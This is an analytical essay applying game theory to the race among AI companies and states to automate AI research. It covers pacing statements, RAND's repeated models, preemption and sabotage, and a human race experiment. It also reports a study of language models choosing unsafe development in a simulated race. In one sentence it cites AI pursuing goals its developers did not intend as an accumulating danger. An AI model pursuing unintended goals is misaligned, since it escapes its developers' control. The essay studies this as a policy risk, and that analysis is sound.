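In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

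The statement rules out deadlock for people who sincerely hold these views, since they prefer joint restraint to a joint race. It also suggests that they think the worst outcome for either side is to hold back alone. But these two preferences, R > P and P > S, hold in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The games differ in whether a company would keep to a slower pace if it were sure that all its rivals were doing so, and the statement does not address that.

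In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed first giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian states. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

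Public support of this kind is weak evidence of what a company would do, because every company gains when its rivals slow down. In the stag hunt with c = 30, even a player that intends to accelerate gets 54 if its rival holds back and 30 if the rival accelerates too, so it has reason to recommend restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower one, though that does not make the call insincere. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader with an 88% chance of winning would keep to a mutual pause even if C were zero, to avoid spoiling a prize it will probably get anyway. A leader's support for pacing is therefore weak evidence of how much it fears disaster, or of what the companies behind it would do.

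Action that requires a sacrifice would be better evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he announced some voluntary steps. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. It is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

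In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the 14-day wait, if maintained throughout the coming acceleration, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

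A player in a single-round prisoner's dilemma would not give up even two weeks, so the steps are some evidence against that model. But they may have benefits that the model leaves out. Amodei writes that Anthropic's responsible practices attract recruits and push competitors to adopt the same practices, and Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race.

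Lifland, who does not run an AI company or a government, himself proposes something closer to a stag hunter's plan. The United States would pause, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

### More than one player on each side

To "cooperate" in RAND's model, a state must get all its companies to slow down. If those companies are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, the state may accelerate even though its government would prefer to hold back. Roussel and colleagues describe such contests within a state as nested games, and note that a party facing an election every four years may favour short-term policies that are bad for the country. Inside a company, too, the researchers who sign a statement may want something different from the investors.

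The number of rivals also matters. Suppose a company will hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that no rival will accelerate, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back. With two rivals, the chance that both hold back is 81%, so the company holds back too. With three, the chance that all hold back is 73%, so the company accelerates, even though no rival has become less trustworthy.

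Treating the whole industry as one player also assumes that companies can make a joint decision, which competition law may forbid. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. An agreement to slow down for safety and a cartel both restrain competition, and a regulator would have to tell them apart without being able to observe the companies' motives.

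## Repeated choices, detection and the end of the race

Alchian and Williams eventually came to cooperate by responding to each other's last move, which is impossible in a game played only once. AI companies and states choose again each time they plan a new system, but under conditions unlike those of 1950. Abraham and colleagues do not compare the two games in detail. The table entries marked "inferred" come from comparing the rules, not from a published source.

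| Question | 1950 game | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Do players see each move at once? | Yes, after every play | Not reliably, so they need ways to detect acceleration |
| Do they know when the game will end? | Yes, at play 100 | No |
| Does one win end the game? | No, every play paid separately | Yes, if the prize is AGI |
| How unequal are the players? | Williams had better payoffs throughout | Uncertain, and an early lead may grow (inferred) |
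| Can a player recover from a loss? | Yes, it was at most two cents a play | Perhaps not, as there may be no later round (inferred) |

In 1950, a player who cooperated for one play too many lost little. Friedman and Oprea used the same reasoning to explain why their students cooperated late in the game. In RAND's example, however, a state that is holding back alone when AGI arrives gets 26, compared with 60 under mutual restraint, and has no next round in which to retaliate.

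### RAND's repeated model

Abraham and colleagues extend their model to an indefinite number of rounds. In each round, both states choose a pace. With probability p, the round ends without AGI and they choose again. Otherwise, AGI arrives and they receive the single-round payoffs. In the example with c = 10, these are T = 74, R = 60, P = 50 and S = 26.

Extra rounds do not help by themselves. If each state had to pick one pace at the start and keep to it, and earned nothing before AGI arrived, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation becomes possible when states can react to each other. Suppose both use grim trigger, with permanent acceleration as the punishment. Each state then has two options:

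- Staying at baseline brings 60 whenever AGI arrives.
- Accelerating brings 74 if AGI arrives in the same round and 50 if it arrives later, for an average of 74 − 24p.

Staying at baseline is better if p is above 14/24, or about 0.58. This is the same threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), as in Flood and Dresher's game with an uncertain end. In RAND's terms, grim trigger sustains cooperation if

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

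The right-hand side is the value of speed multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives before the other state can respond. If that chance is 10% in each round, accelerating is worth 52.4 on average, which is below 60. At 50% it is worth 62, so cheating is the better choice. This is because the race is more likely to end before the cheater suffers the punishment, even though the punishment is no milder.

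A round in this model is, in effect, the time a state needs to notice that its rival has changed pace and to respond. At the threshold, AGI is 2.4 rounds away on average. States that expect AGI in two years must therefore be able to detect and answer acceleration within ten months, and states that expect it in six months must do so within two and a half months. If the rival never notices, a state that cheats gets 74 instead of 60, however distant AGI is. Abraham and colleagues conclude that punishment can work only if countries can detect that their rivals are not cooperating.

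They hold p constant and leave a changing p to later work. Suppose both states know that AGI will become more likely over time, and that from some round on its chance of arriving will always exceed 42%. From that round on, both will accelerate regardless of what happened before. In the round just before it, neither can lose future cooperation by accelerating, so both accelerate. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first, just as it did from play 100. Real players may not reason so far back, as the 1950 session showed, but trusting a rival for one round too long is much more harmful here.

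In the model, acceleration also affects who gets AGI first but not how soon it arrives. If one state's acceleration lowered p from 0.7 to 0.5 in that round, cheating would be worth 62 instead of 57.2, and cooperation would fail.

The full model includes returns that the states earn before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues show that when p is high enough, cooperation is stable as long as these returns are larger under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration. But companies sell their systems in the meantime, and better systems probably earn more. With p = 0.9, an average of nine rounds pass before AGI arrives. If mutual acceleration earned each state 2 more per round than mutual restraint, the extra 18 would outweigh the expected harm of 10, and both states would prefer to race, as in a deadlock.

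### Near the finish

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that are already racing and must decide whether to deploy AGI first. Deploying it costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the first state gets its full value, V, while the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are:

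- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. A state prefers to deploy first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region", where a state deploys AGI although it expects to lose by it. With π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 100, the region runs from V = 12.5 to V = 37.5. Raising D to 400 moves the upper limit to 112.5 and leaves the lower limit unchanged.

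If each state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, greater danger makes it more eager to deploy first. In the example with D = 100, a state that puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70% would deploy first even if AGI had no value, to prevent its rival from doing so.

The cancellation assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy. RAND's c drops out for the same reason when a rival is certain to accelerate. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the rival will also wait, and that both get 0 if neither deploys. In the same example, a state would then deploy first only if V were above 25, and this threshold would rise with D. Tan's result therefore applies to states that are each certain the other will deploy if they wait. It does not show that fear of catastrophe cannot help persuade them to hold back together.

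Better information about a rival can make Tan's race safer early on but more dangerous near the end. Early on, reliable monitoring can show the leader that its rival is far from AGI, so the leader can take time to make its own system safe. Near the end, monitoring can show the laggard that it is about to lose, and the laggard may then rush out an unsafe system first. Tan calls this "breakout" instability. *Racing to the Precipice* likewise finds that knowing more about rivals' capabilities can increase the danger.

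Tan's remedy is to combine verification with a promise to share the prize. In the example with D = 100, a 40% share for the second state would delay deployment until its expected benefits to both states exceeded its costs to them. But a state that had won complete dominance could break the promise, and the loser could do little about it.

### Sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each side sabotages the other. Root finds that adding repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, or preemptive strikes increases the instability. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse, the spread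 of AGI to other actors, and AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the threat of preventive sabotage by rivals to deter states from aggressive bids for sole dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In RAND's repeated model, such a threat would be more effective than grim trigger. If sabotage left a cheater with 0 instead of 50, cooperation would require only that p be above about 0.19. Rivals would still have to catch the cheater in time, however, and they could also sabotage a state that was keeping its word.

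### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a repeated race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Each player then saw the other's choice, so neither could hide an unsafe choice. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company furthest ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

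A winner who had made unsafe choices risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, for a player who chose unsafe development every time, and proportionally lower for players who chose it less often. Players who tied for first place faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

The payoffs in a single round were T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which is a deadlock because two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. The prize and the setback change this over a whole race. Two players who always choose safe development can expect 50 + 9 = 59 units each, while two who never do can expect (50 + 18)(1 − risk), or 68(1 − risk). Mutual unsafe play is therefore worse for both once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%.

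The table uses Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas to give the expected totals when each player either always or never chooses unsafe development. The last column shows the average rate of unsafe choices they observed from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64.0% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 55.8% |
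| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56.4% |

A prisoner's dilemma in this sense requires a maximum risk between about 13% and 51%, and none of the treatments falls in that range. But players could mix safe and unsafe choices across rounds. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize, and in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, it carries only a 10% risk of a setback. So the temptation to defect remained, and in Fernández Domingos and Han's analysis unconditional safety is never an equilibrium.

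Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the rates were almost identical. They added the 10% treatment later. Players made unsafe choices more often in that treatment, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. Attitude to risk, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict players' choices.

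The clearest pattern was that players were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice rose by about a third with each further step behind. This effect was barely significant, and only in the analysis that accounted for players' first move. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses, and they warn against interpreting the results as cause and effect.

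In this experiment, each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, whereas in RAND's model acceleration by either state imposes the cost c on both. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that also hurts their rival. Concern for others might make them more careful, but a selfish player would have less reason for restraint if the risk were shared, because a rival's unsafe choices could cause the disaster anyway. It is discouraging that over half of choices were unsafe even when players endangered only themselves.

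### The same race between language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the average rate of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 22%, Claude Opus 5 averaged 33%, and GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average of 56%.

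People and Claude Opus 5 played differently, although their averages were similar. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Opus 5 used only two. Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high. This is roughly what a player should do given the payoffs in the table, if they expect the other player to reason in the same way. People's choices varied much less with the risk.

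The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Telling a model to play as a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results are therefore poor evidence that the models have any fixed attitude to risk.

A sensible-looking move also does not show that a model has understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They did not run the same test on the larger models, so it is unclear how well those models understood the race.

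### What audits could reveal to rivals

Players in these experiments saw every move immediately. AI companies would need someone to check their rivals' conduct for them, and some have now agreed to outside audits. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

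These audits have not begun, so we can only infer what rivals could learn from them. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the company had run its safety tests and whether managers had overruled the results. If rivals could see the findings and trusted the auditor, a company would find it harder to cut back on safety in secret.

The audits would probably reveal less about speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Unless companies agree on a pace, an auditor cannot catch one exceeding it. A company could follow all its safety procedures and still accelerate by moving more computing power to its next model. Monitoring computing hardware directly, which Tan also recommends, would reveal this better.

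Audits would also have to be frequent. In RAND's example with an average wait of two years, states had ten months to detect acceleration and respond, so an annual audit could come too late. More detailed reports could create the danger Tan describes if they showed a rival that a company was about to reach AGI. Auditors might avoid this by reporting only whether a company was following its safety rules, but its rivals would still have to guess how close it was to AGI.

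None of the six companies is Chinese, so the audits give the US government no evidence about China's pace. The Chinese government would learn about American companies from the audits only if it could see the findings and believed them.
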